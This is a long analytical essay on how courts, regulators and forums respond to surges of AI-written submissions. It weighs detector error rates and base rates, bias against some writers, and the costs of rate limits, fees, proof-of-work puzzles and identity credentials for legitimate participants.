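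Research on other political topics points the same way. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants in total. It included only studies that compared a metaphor with a non-metaphorical version, so it covers Steen and colleagues' experiments but not the 2011 ones. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the metaphor would lean further towards the view it suggests than one who didn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect. Earlier overviews by Sopory and Dillard (2002) and Van Stee (2018) also found metaphors more persuasive than literal language.

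Within that average, metaphorical words had an effect of only 0.04, while metaphorical concepts, such as treating an election as a military contest, had an effect of 0.22. An institution that deleted "attack" from its reports but kept describing an enemy, a perimeter and a defence might therefore change very little. However, the two figures come from different sets of studies, and a story about strategy may differ from a story about policy in more than its metaphor.

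Effects were also larger on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes (0.10). Beliefs included who was to blame and how serious a threat was, the judgements that "attack" seems most likely to influence. Brugman and colleagues found no significant effect on what people intended to do, and none of the studies measured actual political behaviour.

None of the experiments described here tested the words "DDoS", "Sybil" or "adversary", or studied officials deciding what to do with submissions. Officials have more expertise than most of the participants and may have to justify their decisions, which could reduce the effect. They may also see the same word every day for years.

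Researchers could test the word's effect directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could give officials identical figures about a surge of comments, call it an "attack" for half of them and an "increase in submissions" for the rest, and ask whether the agency should require proof of identity. They would need about 1,300 officials to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the 2015 experiment.

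The word "flood" would need testing too, because it isn't neutral even though it accuses nobody. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* gives the example of "refugee flood", a phrase that suggests building barriers. A regulator that described thousands of comments as a flood might first think of ways to keep them out, even if hiring more readers would be better.

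### Security language and exceptional measures

Words can also matter because of what they allow people in authority to do. This is the subject of securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others in the "Copenhagen School" of international relations developed in the 1990s. According to the theory, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as the state, and an audience accepts this. Whether or not the threat is real, the speaker can then justify emergency measures that people would normally reject.

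Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum applied the Copenhagen School's theory of securitization to computer networks in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). Their case study is a wave of denial-of-service attacks on Estonian government and commercial websites in 2007, which some people called the first war in cyberspace. Hansen and Nissenbaum identify three ways people turn computer problems into security issues.

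- *Hypersecuritisation* connects a technical failure to a chain of disasters that could engulf a whole society.
- *Everyday security practices* draw in ordinary people, who learn to see their own habits as part of the defence.
- *Technification* presents the problem as one for technical experts, whose solutions then seem politically neutral.

Rogaway describes a similar process in the debate over encryption, though he doesn't use the theory's terms. In a 2014 speech, James Comey, then director of the FBI, presented privacy as a personal good and security as a collective one, and warned that encryption would help terrorists and other "bad guys". Rogaway argues that anyone who accepts this view will tend to accept more surveillance. He contrasts it with the view that surveillance is an instrument of power, which makes encryption look like protection. Rogaway campaigns against mass surveillance,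 so he isn't neutral, but his example shows how much the argument can depend on who is seen as the threat.

The responses to AI-written submissions fit securitisation theory only partly. The Australian health minister's remarks about bots supported a ban on anonymous requests for information, which would also affect people with good reasons to hide their names. But both that ban and California's new law began as ordinary bills that opponents could criticise, whereas full securitisation would have cut that debate short.

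Technification is the more likely danger for a court or regulator, because it doesn't require an emergency. Clarke could keep his magazine's detection criteria secret, since editors don't owe authors a reasoned judgment. If a court kept its criteria secret on the advice of its security staff, it would be withholding the reasons for a decision about someone's claim. The staff might see the decision as routine maintenance, but the claimant would have no way to show that the filter had made a mistake.

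## How legitimate participants come to be flagged

Companies that sell filtering software tend to advertise its accuracy, but the chance that a court's filter was wrong to stop a claimant's filing also depends on what share of submissions are hostile.

### False alarms when attackers are rare

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated the problem with a medical test. One person in 10,000 has the disease, and the test gives the right answer for 99% of people who have it and 99% of people who don't. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, but so do 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

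The calculation uses Bayes' rule. For a detector of hostile submissions, let *b* be the base rate (the share of all submissions that are hostile), *d* the share of hostile submissions that the detector catches, and *f* the share of legitimate ones that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged submission is hostile is then

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Axelsson applied the rule to intrusion detection, which searches a computer network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. In his example, a small network logs a million entries a day and suffers two intrusions that each affect ten entries, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If the software flagged all 20 of those entries and wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless ones, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in every 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected the person watching the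 alarms to start ignoring them. He cited research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

The same arithmetic matters in a consultation, even with a much higher base rate. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 submissions, of which 200 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile submissions and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones.

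| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged submissions are hostile. An official who treated a flag as proof would wrongly judge 490 people to be hostile, and 20 hostile submissions would still go unflagged.

If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate submissions instead of 5%, about 95% of its flags would be right. A higher base rate would also make its flags more reliable. At Clarkesworld, 38% of submissions in early February 2023 led to a ban, and at that base rate about 92% of the original detector's flags would be right. A magazine can therefore trust a flag from the same software far more during a surge than in a quiet month.

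An agency sees only the 670 flags and must infer the base rate from them. If it knows that the detector wrongly flags 5% of legitimate submissions, it can calculate that about 200 submissions are hostile. But if the true rate were 6.7%, the detector would produce 670 flags even if no submission were hostile. An agency that relies on a vendor's estimate of *f* could therefore mistake a small error in that estimate for an attack.

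*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* says that acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course. An agency might likewise act only on submissions that failed two checks. If the checks erred independently, 162 hostile submissions and about 25 legitimate ones would fail both, so 87% of those flagged twice would be hostile. But someone whose ordinary writing style sets off one detector may well set off the next, in which case the second flag adds little evidence of hostility.

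### Testing for AI when the concern is hostility

Hostile and legitimate submissions may differ only in intent, which an agency can't determine from the text. It may therefore test for something easier to measure, such as whether AI wrote the submission. Suppose that 40% of the 9,800 legitimate participants write with AI, and that all 200 hostile submissions are AI-written. The agency buys a detector that catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text.

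| Submissions | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, written with AI | 3,920 | 3,724 |
| Legitimate, written without AI | 5,880 | 59 |
| Hostile, written with AI | 200 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,973 |

This detector identifies AI use more accurately than the previous one did, but under 5% of the submissions it flags are hostile. Improving it further would barely help. A perfect AI detector would flag 4,120 submissions, of which 3,920 would come from legitimate participants who used AI and only 200 (4.9%) would be hostile.

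The term "false positive" can hide this problem. The vendor could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that its software flags 1% of human-written texts. But the agency needs to know what share of legitimate participants it flags, which is 39% here.

The example also makes flagging look more useful by assuming that all hostile participants use AI. If only half did, 2.5% of the flagged submissions would be hostile, hardly more than the 2% in the whole batch. If everyone used AI, as the people who report vulnerabilities to curl now seem to, flagging AI use would not help identify hostile participants.

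### Error rates of AI-text detectors

Many people still judge AI detectors by a 2023 study. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts how Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

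The cause seems to have been predictable wording. Some early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard the next word is for a language model to predict, and learners with a limited vocabulary tend to write predictable sentences. When ChatGPT was used to enrich the vocabulary of the essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that simplifying the vocabulary of American schoolchildren's essays made detectors flag more of them.

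Schnell warns that these results may not apply to current systems, and later tests have found far fewer errors. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. About half of these predate ChatGPT, so the researchers could treat any flag on them as a mistake. Of the two commercial detectors tested, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of the earlier applicants and Pangram 0.3%. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher error rate for international applicants or those who had taken an English test.

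Three other studies found even fewer errors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) combined 24 collections of texts and also tested general-purpose AI models as detectors. One co-author of that last paper works for Pangram's maker.

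| Study | Human-written texts | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2023 | 91 TOEFL essays | Seven detectors | 61.3% on average |
| Isley and colleagues | Applications from before ChatGPT | GPTZero | 0.8% of applicants |
| Isley and colleagues | The same applications | Pangram | 0.3% of applicants |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | GPTZero and Pangram | None |
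| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts | GPTZero and Pangram | None |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 English texts | Pangram | None |
| Desai and colleagues | The same texts | Gemini 4 Carbon | One |

As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on *n* texts could still have a true error rate as high as 3/*n*. That is 1.5% after 200 texts, but only about 0.03% after 9,687. In a consultation with a million human-written comments, the first rate would wrongly flag 15,000 of them, and the second about 300. Comments and court filings may also give different results from the essays, abstracts and articles in these tests.

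The error rate also depends on which results count as flags. GPTZero's low rate in the admissions study counts only essays it classed as AI-written with high confidence. When Isley and colleagues also counted lower-confidence results and essays classed as "mixed", the error rate per essay rose about tenfold.

Current detectors have more trouble with text that a person wrote and AI then edited. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These edits could go well beyond correcting grammar, so it was arguably correct to flag the wording as shaped by AI. But the scores couldn't be used to tell whether a researcher had used AI to polish her own abstract or to write one from scratch.

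Karr and colleagues then put the AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through a "humaniser", a program that disguises AI text. The detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the results. If an institution punished people based on these scores, someone who openly used AI to tidy a paragraph would be at greater risk than someone who took steps to hide it.

Newer models may be able to separate wording from ideas. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge who had come up with a text's ideas and who had written the prose. When a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 credited the ideas to a person 99% of the time. This ability would help a researcher who used AI to polish her own summary. It would do less to expose a lobbyist who poses as a thousand invented residents, since he may have thought of the arguments himself.

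Such a check could also reveal more than an agency intended. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from the text alone.

Bot detectors test whether a person or a program is filling in a form, regardless of who wrote the text. Regulations.gov, the US government's site for public comments, uses one called reCAPTCHA, which presents a box to tick and analyses the visitor's behaviour. An agency cannot easily measure how often such a check wrongly flags a person, because someone who fails it and gives up leaves no comment.

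### What human readers notice

Before buying software, an office might trust its staff to recognise machine-written letters. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 test of this by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University. Undergraduates wrote letters for and against various policies, and the researchers used these as examples for GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 US state legislators.

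Legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the AI-written ones, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023). The difference was statistically significant but small. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health. AI-written emails got slightly more replies on education, though that could have been chance, and their reply rate was about four percentage points lower on policing, taxes and reproductive rights.

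A reply is only indirect evidence that an office believed an email, since it may answer one it doubts or ignore one it believes. The human-written emails weren't authentic either, because a group of students could not have been constituents of 7,200 legislators across the country. A perfect test for AI would therefore have passed thousands of emails that misrepresented where the public stood.

Some legislators later explained that they recognise fakes by looking for local details. A few represent districts so small that they treat an unfamiliar name as a sign of a fake. One noticed an email from a "Rebecca" who claimed to be a single father. These clues also produce false positives, since a real constituent might not mention the town, and nobody will recognise the name of someone who has just moved there.

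Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have picked out the AI-written one about 70% of the time. Of the essays they thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero classed 32% as something else, so many of their suspicions may have been wrong.

The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written. The effect was small, about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale for each step towards "very likely AI", but it remained after controlling for essay quality and for whether GPTZero had classed the essay as AI-written. An applicant could therefore lose marks for sounding like a chatbot without having used one. The programme had banned AI but did not screen for it, so these applicants would never have learned that anyone suspected them.

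A public accusation at least gives the writer a chance to respond. In May 2026, a writer with a story in the literary magazine *Granta* was accused of using AI. Desai and colleagues recount that the magazine asked Claude whether AI had written the story and was widely mocked for it. The accusation failed, and the story later won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize.

### Who bears the errors

Second-language writers can be flagged more often even if a detector makes no more mistakes about them. In the latest admissions round that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. These applicants had promised not to use AI. But if a consultation permitted AI and still treated its use as suspicious, people writing in a second language might be flagged nearly twice as often as others without having broken any rule.

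The older bias, in which detectors mistake a learner's own writing for AI text, probably depends on the language and the subject. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable on average than those by native speakers, the opposite of the pattern in English. *Style as a Confound* (2026) suggests that some high scores for non-native academic writing may reflect the conventions of a discipline rather than the writer's command of English. Karr and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of chemistry abstracts, though some writers may have used AI.

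There is less evidence about disabled writers. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When the researchers cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for posts from the autistic forums after adjusting for other features of the text. The study can't show how current detectors behave, and the researchers had to infer who was autistic from which forums people posted in. Bot checks can also cause problems for disabled people. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites research that found the version of reCAPTCHA on Regulations.gov still presents obstacles to people with visual impairments.

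First-time participants have no record to help them rebut a flag, so any test that relies on earlier contact, like the one for flash events, puts them at a disadvantage. Some rules are also explicitly stricter for newcomers. For example, an earlier policy on LessWrong, an online forum for essays on reasoning and AI, barred first-time writers from including any AI text but let established users write with AI help.

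Members of organised groups look suspicious because their letters are alike. In the net neutrality consultation, only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of them. Kreps and Kriner say this repetition made the manipulation easy to detect. But a genuine petition drive produces the same pattern. A group that has AI reword each letter might pass a check for duplicates and then be flagged by a test for AI-generated text.

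An agency could let people clear themselves by confirming that they sent a comment. But so few people replied in the South Coast case that rejecting comments from those who didn't would have excluded nearly everyone who was asked.

### Banning a tool or banning a conduct

A rule can forbid a tool, such as AI, or a type of conduct, such as impersonation. LessWrong's current policy is mainly about the tool. Text that a model wrote or substantially edited must go in a labelled block, and software rejects posts that score above a threshold on an AI detector. Authors may use AI for research and light editing.

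The forum's moderators defend the rule by arguing that writing is a form of testimony. A reader who sees "I was surprised by this" wants to know that somebody was surprised. If a model added the sentence, the author may be unable to defend it when asked. LessWrong moderators say that people, including experienced users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they really stand behind AI-edited text. With a rule about the tool, moderators don't have to judge each author's sincerity.

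Such a rule can also be cheap to enforce. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking a thousand documents with one general-purpose model at $27. Schneier and Sanders, writing on Schneier on Security, doubted that any editor or technology could keep telling human writing from machine writing. Ten months later, the technology can still tell them apart if nobody has disguised the text, but the humaniser results suggest that it often fails on disguised text.

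The line between AI-edited and AI-written text is harder to draw. One established LessWrong contributor dictates a draft, has a model tidy it and edits the result. He feared that the site's policy would force him to label several of his popular posts as AI-written. Moderators told him the posts were fine, partly because the detector hadn't flagged them. A newcomer who worked the same way would have to guess where the limit was.

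A ban also depends on people obeying it when they could break it without being caught. The master's programme made applicants sign a statement that they had not used AI, and 56% of the latest group submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written.

The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, tried asking authors to disclose their use of AI. Some people disclosed when they didn't need to, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. Since July, the site has automatically labelled posts by their Pangram score, using broad categories from "Partly AI-written" upwards, and authors can dispute a label. A wrong label harms the author less than rejection would, although many readers may skip a labelled post.

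The case for banning conduct is that it targets the harm directly. A rule against impersonation covers a forger who uses no AI but not a resident who uses a chatbot to word her complaint. The Brennan Center recommends letting agencies disregard submissions "shown to have been fraudulently transmitted by bots", which puts the burden of proof on the agency. It also thinks that only a highly accurate screening tool would satisfy the law on federal rulemaking.

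The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on what the agency bans. In the earlier example, the AI detector flagged 3,973 submissions. If the agency had banned AI, 3,914 of those flags (98.5%) would have been correct, but fewer than 5% would have been if it had banned only hostile conduct.

An institution can therefore choose a rule on AI use by asking what it needs from the text. A magazine that sells human fiction has good reason to ban AI, as does an admissions office that wants to see how well applicants write unaided. A regulator wants to know whether a valve will fail or how a rule would affect a tenant, and AI can help people explain either. Some institutions need both kinds of rule. *Policy for LLM (AI) Use*, from the browser-testing project web-platform-tests, allows AI-written code but requires people to write the main text of their own discussions. Reviewers can run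 code to see whether it works, but in a discussion they need to know what the contributor thinks.

A ban on conduct is slower to enforce because someone has to contact the supposed senders or trace who paid for a campaign, often after the decision. It also does little to reduce the number of submissions to read. Even if an agency identified all 200 hostile submissions in the example, it would still have 9,800 left.

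## What the borrowed defences cost legitimate users

When an agency still has thousands of legitimate submissions to read, each term from network security suggests a way to cope. "Denial of service" suggests rate limits, blocking and fees, "Sybil attack" suggests identity checks, and "adversary" suggests keeping somebody out. These measures can all reduce the number of submissions, but partly by turning away people entitled to make them.

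### Rate limits and blocking

A rate limit caps how much each sender can submit in a given period. Scrapbox's *Massive Public Comment Submission with Generated AI* (2025), quoting the newspaper Sankei, reports on Japan's consultation on its national energy plan. The economy ministry found that 46 people had each sent ten or more comments. Together they sent 3,940, about a tenth of the total, and the ministry believed they had used AI. A cap of ten per person would have removed 3,480 of these comments and none from anyone else.

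It isn't clear that these people were abusing the process. In a January 2025 guide to a government comment form, the Japanese environmental group Kiko Network (2025) explained that each form should contain one opinion and that people could submit several forms, with or without giving a name. If the energy consultation had the same rules, someone with twelve points to make about a long plan would have needed twelve forms. That doesn't easily explain an average of 86 comments each, but a cap of ten would also have kept that person from submitting all twelve points.

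A limit per person also requires the agency to tell people apart. When names are optional, it has to use something else, and Schmitz and colleagues report that Japanese authorities blocked submissions to the energy consultation by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Such a block is quick to set up and stops anyone who keeps sending from one place. It also stops everyone else on that connection, such as other people using a library's computers, while a sender who switches to a mobile phone can continue. People without their own connection are the most likely to be blocked by accident.

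Blocking software without also blocking people has become harder. The Kill-Bots system relied on picture puzzles that hijacked machines could not solve, but Schmitz and colleagues note that such puzzles no longer reliably identify human visitors.

### Making senders pay

To deter junk mail, the cryptographers Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle for each message, a technique now known as proof of work. They rejected an ordinary fee because a note to a friend shouldn't cost as much as a stamp.

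The puzzle has to be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving a thousand of them must cost about a thousand times as much as solving one. In the simplest version, the sender's computer turns the message, the recipient's address and the time into a number *x*. It then has to find a number *y* such that

*y*² ≡ *x* (mod *p*),

which means that *y*² and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by a large prime number *p*. If *p* is 1,024 binary digits long, finding *y* takes about a thousand multiplications, but the recipient can check it with one. A solution can't be reused for another recipient because *x* would be different.

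If sending each message requires solving a puzzle that takes ten seconds, someone writing to a friend will hardly notice, but a computer running all day can send only 8,640 messages. Dwork and Naor also proposed letting senders of legitimate bulk mail, such as a call for papers, pay an authority that knew a shortcut to the solution. Recipients could exempt people they already corresponded with.

The scheme assumes that spammers have to use their own computers. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated what would happen if they didn't. They estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists. If spammers controlled a million hijacked machines, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a puzzle that took almost six minutes, limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. Even spammers who bought their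 own equipment might profit unless the puzzle took about 43 seconds, which would limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day.

In one day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, most people sent few messages, but they sent them in bursts while their computers were on. Converted to an hourly rate, the stricter of these limits would have delayed 13% of legitimate users and the looser one 5%. Honest senders would have had to use their own computing time, while many spammers would have used other people's computers.

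Cynthia Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable, according to CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure. The same article describes Camp and Liu's attempt to repair it by combining proof of work with a record of each machine's past behaviour. A machine sending email for the first time has at least a 95% chance of sending spam, so treating newcomers with suspicion makes more sense for email than for a public consultation.

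A fee in money has a similar weakness, because the person who pays it may be spending an employer's money. If the South Coast air district had charged $5 for each email about its gas appliance rules, a campaign of 20,000 emails would have cost $100,000. An industry can afford that if a rule threatens its sales, and Chevron gave the Bay Area Council more than that in a single quarter. Many residents would not pay $5 to send one email that might make no difference.

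Suppose that 2,000 residents would write for nothing, and that half of them give up when they see the fee.

| | No fee | $5 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from the campaign | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Letters from residents | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Campaign's share of all letters | 91% | 95% |
| Cost to the campaign | $0 | $100,000 |

If a fee deters a larger share of residents' letters than of a campaign's, the agency has slightly less to read and a more distorted picture of what people think. The fee corrects the balance only if it deters a larger share of the campaign's letters, which can happen when the campaign sends enough of them. At $5 each, the broadband industry's 8.5 million comments on net neutrality would have cost another $42.5 million, at least five times what the industry spent. The fee would also have stopped the teenager who sent 7.7 million comments on the other side, because he couldn't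 have paid it. But a fee takes no account of senders' intentions, so it would also have stopped a low-income resident who couldn't pay.

An agency could waive the fee for people who can't afford it, as US federal courts do, but they would have to complete another form to apply for the waiver. Schmitz and colleagues point out that in many places it is illegal to charge people who apply for welfare.

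David Rosenthal objects more generally on DSHR's Blog that any burden meant to deter fake people, whether in money, computing time or paperwork, also falls somewhat on real people. His post *The Permissionless Catch-22* (2026) illustrates the problem with some friends who want to protect political satire from powerful politicians by storing it on a network that anyone can join. The network is secure only if many independent people run a machine for it, so joining has to be cheap for volunteers, which also makes it cheap for an attacker.

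Rosenthal thinks the attacker even has the advantage. The volunteers have to buy machines and keep paying to run them for as long as they want the satire to survive, while the attacker can rent many machines for one assault. Consultations have much the same problem. A resident who follows local affairs would pay the fee repeatedly for years, but a company may need to win only once.

Charging a fee for each identity can still help. At $5 per identity, someone who poses as 10,000 people pays $50,000, while someone who appears once pays $5. Whether the fee deters the first without also deterring the second depends on what each hopes to gain, and a resident's own share of the benefit from cleaner air may be too small to justify even a modest fee.

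### Proving that a commenter is a person

Douceur's solution to the Sybil attack was a trusted authority that vouches for identities. In an earlier post on DSHR's Blog (2023), Rosenthal distinguishes systems that require an authority's permission to join from systems that anyone can join, which have to defend themselves against Sybil attacks. Most public consultations are of the second kind.

The obvious authority is the state. Schmitz and colleagues report that over 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, and that four of the countries they studied (Denmark, Estonia, Singapore and South Korea) make it mandatory. They recommend connecting digital identity to the services most exposed to flooding. An office could then enforce a limit per person automatically. It could also fill in forms with information the government already holds, which would make applying easier for people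 entitled to a benefit.

Rosenthal's objection is therefore weaker in some countries than in others. Where people already use a digital identity to file their taxes, commenting on a bus route takes one more login. Where they don't, a resident would have to enrol first and might reasonably decide that commenting isn't worth the effort.

Enrolment may deter some residents from commenting, and so may the fear that their data will leak. Kelly Hickler raises the second concern in Planning Magazine and suggests asking for no more than a ZIP code. The planning academic Nader Afzalan would go further and establish who commenters are and what kind of community they represent, perhaps granting them anonymity afterwards. A forger can supply a ZIP code as easily as a resident can, since marketing lists usually include addresses, and the checks that would stop forgers also require more of residents.

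A personhood credential is meant to avoid this trade-off by proving that its holder is a distinct real person without revealing which one. Some of the researchers who warned about AI swarms have proposed "verified-yet-anonymous" credentials of this kind, in a passage quoted on DSHR's Blog. They don't want people to hand identity documents to technology companies, because that would endanger whistleblowers and dissidents. One possible design would work like this for a woman who wants to comment on a draft rule:

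1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that she is a real person who doesn't already have a credential.
2. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
3. When she comments, her phone combines the secret with the name of the consultation to produce a code. It also produces a mathematical proof that an issuer certified the secret behind the code.
4. If she comments again, her phone produces the same code, so the agency knows that both comments came from one person. Her code for any other consultation is different, so agencies can't link her comments by comparing codes.

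The credential's cryptography hides a commenter's name, but an AI model might still identify her from the text of her comment, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with many anonymous peer reviewers. An engineer who reports a faulty valve may also reveal who she is by what she knows. The issuer has a record that each commenter enrolled, though not of how she used the credential.

Some people would have trouble enrolling because they lack documents or a suitable phone. Having several issuers, including offices where people can apply in person, could help. But if five issuers work separately, one person could collect five credentials and comment five times. The issuers could prevent this by sharing a list of everyone they had enrolled, which would create the kind of central database the credential was supposed to make unnecessary.

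The agency could accommodate people who need complete anonymity by making the credential optional. It would read every comment for its reasons and facts, but count only those with a credential when reporting how many people supported the rule. The engineer could then send her warning without enrolling anywhere. This would protect the count but wouldn't reduce how much the agency has to read.

Requiring a working credential would have stopped most of the fake comments on net neutrality, because copying someone's name from a marketing list doesn't provide their credential. But a campaign could still pay 20,000 residents $5 each, again a total of $100,000, to approve letters they hadn't read, and every letter would pass the check. The agency would know how many people took part but would be misled about what they thought.

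### Shutting people out

The natural response to an identified adversary is to refuse whatever they send. Dwork and Naor mention in a footnote that a recipient could keep a list of senders who are denied all access. Such a list does little harm in email, because people may choose whose messages they read and a refused sender can write to someone else. It does more harm at a benefits office, because a person barred from it has no other office to try.

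Excluding someone also depends on checking identity. Someone who forges names can return under a new one, so banning a name works best against honest people, who keep using the same name. Courts handle vexatious litigants more carefully than a mail filter would, and still let them file with permission.

An institution can also exclude submissions without banning anybody. Schmitz and colleagues found that authorities in Germany and Japan had dismissed consultation responses in batches, and described this as apparently effective. It presumably saved work, but if an agency discards several thousand comments because they look alike, it loses any fact that only one of them contained, and the sender of that comment never learns whether anyone considered it.

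When Japan's Ministry of the Environment received comments on a draft climate plan, it grouped those that made the same point, set out their substance largely in the commenters' own words, and answered each group once. Commenters can look for their own argument in the list and see the ministry's answer. US regulators already have to answer comments in much the same way.

### What governments have done so far

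Governments responded to the surge in 56% of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. These responses were usually small, such as guidance on the use of AI.

- In 14 cases, governments added friction, as Japan did when it blocked IP addresses. Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests.
- In 13, they redesigned part of the service. All of these changes were minor, such as a South Korean service that checks whether case numbers are genuine.
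- In 21, they introduced AI tools of their own. Brazil used them to detect fake medical certificates, and British planning authorities to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of comments.

The researchers think friction would be enough to stop most floods. It is also the quickest response, since a fee needs little more than a payment system. But they object that it keeps out poorer people, those less comfortable with computers and others who are vulnerable, making access to public services less equal. Redesign avoids much of this but can take years, or decades for large projects. They fear that governments will put off preparing and then add friction because nothing else can be ready in time.

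Schmitz and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the responses in their dataset succeeded, so they infer that friction works from earlier surges and from research on public services. Convenience probably does affect demand. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. But the researchers also say that friction may not deter hostile senders, and that it doesn't directly address long and complex submissions, which were the more common problem in their data. If most senders are acting in good faith, as the researchers believe, friction will reduce a flood mainly by discouraging those people.

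*When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, similarly says that fees and identity checks conflict with the aim of making services accessible. Schmitz helped to develop the article, so it isn't independent support.

Governments can also reduce what a successful claim is worth, or fine people whose applications fail. These measures would work however capable AI became. They may become unavoidable, because some governments budget on the assumption that many people won't claim what they are owed. The British government, for example, bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If chatbots help more eligible people apply, the money may run short even though every claim is genuine. Cutting the benefit would balance the budget by giving less to people who are entitled to it, and fines would deter careful applicants who aren't sure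 of the rules.

### Measures that presume no attacker

An institution can reduce its workload without treating anyone as hostile. mySociety, a British charity that runs civic websites, observes that friction has rationed many public services, often without anybody deciding that it should. Its *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* warns against recreating that friction just as thoughtlessly, and says institutions should choose their criteria for rationing openly where resources really are scarce.

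A structured form asks for specific facts in separate fields, with a limit on length. It helps with the long letters that burden the German social courts, and software can sometimes process the answers directly. But it serves people badly if their problem doesn't fit the fields, so there has to be room for an explanation somewhere. In a few cases, the government can do away with the form. TNO suggests paying some benefits automatically to people who qualify, so there would be no applications to flood the system with.

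A form does little against an organised campaign. AI can easily fill in short fields, and those fields would hide the chatbot style that agency staff now use to notice a surge.

De-duplication software groups identical or nearly identical submissions. Revesz (2024), in *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process*, reports that one US agency used it to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. Nobody is excluded if staff read one copy from each group along with anything that individual senders added. But a campaign that uses AI to reword every letter can leave an agency with 300,000 comments that all look distinct.

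Newer tools compare opinions instead of wording. RadicalxChange, a non-profit that promotes new forms of democratic participation, recommends software that looks for positions with support among people who otherwise disagree. In its *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, ten thousand letters with the same message count as one view held by one cluster of people. To cheat, a campaign would have to invent supporters who disagreed about everything else. This is harder than sending copies, but a well-designed AI swarm might do it, and RadicalxChange relies on checking where comments came from to catch it. An institution that feared such a campaign would return to checking identities.

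RadicalxChange favours greater capacity over friction because friction can't distinguish a bot campaign from a constituent who has finally found the right words. It gives the example of a go-kart track in Sydney whose lease was under threat. The operators appealed for support on social media, and their fans, with help from AI, sent the city council 3,682 submissions, far more than the previous record of 800 for a development application. The operators boasted that staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words.

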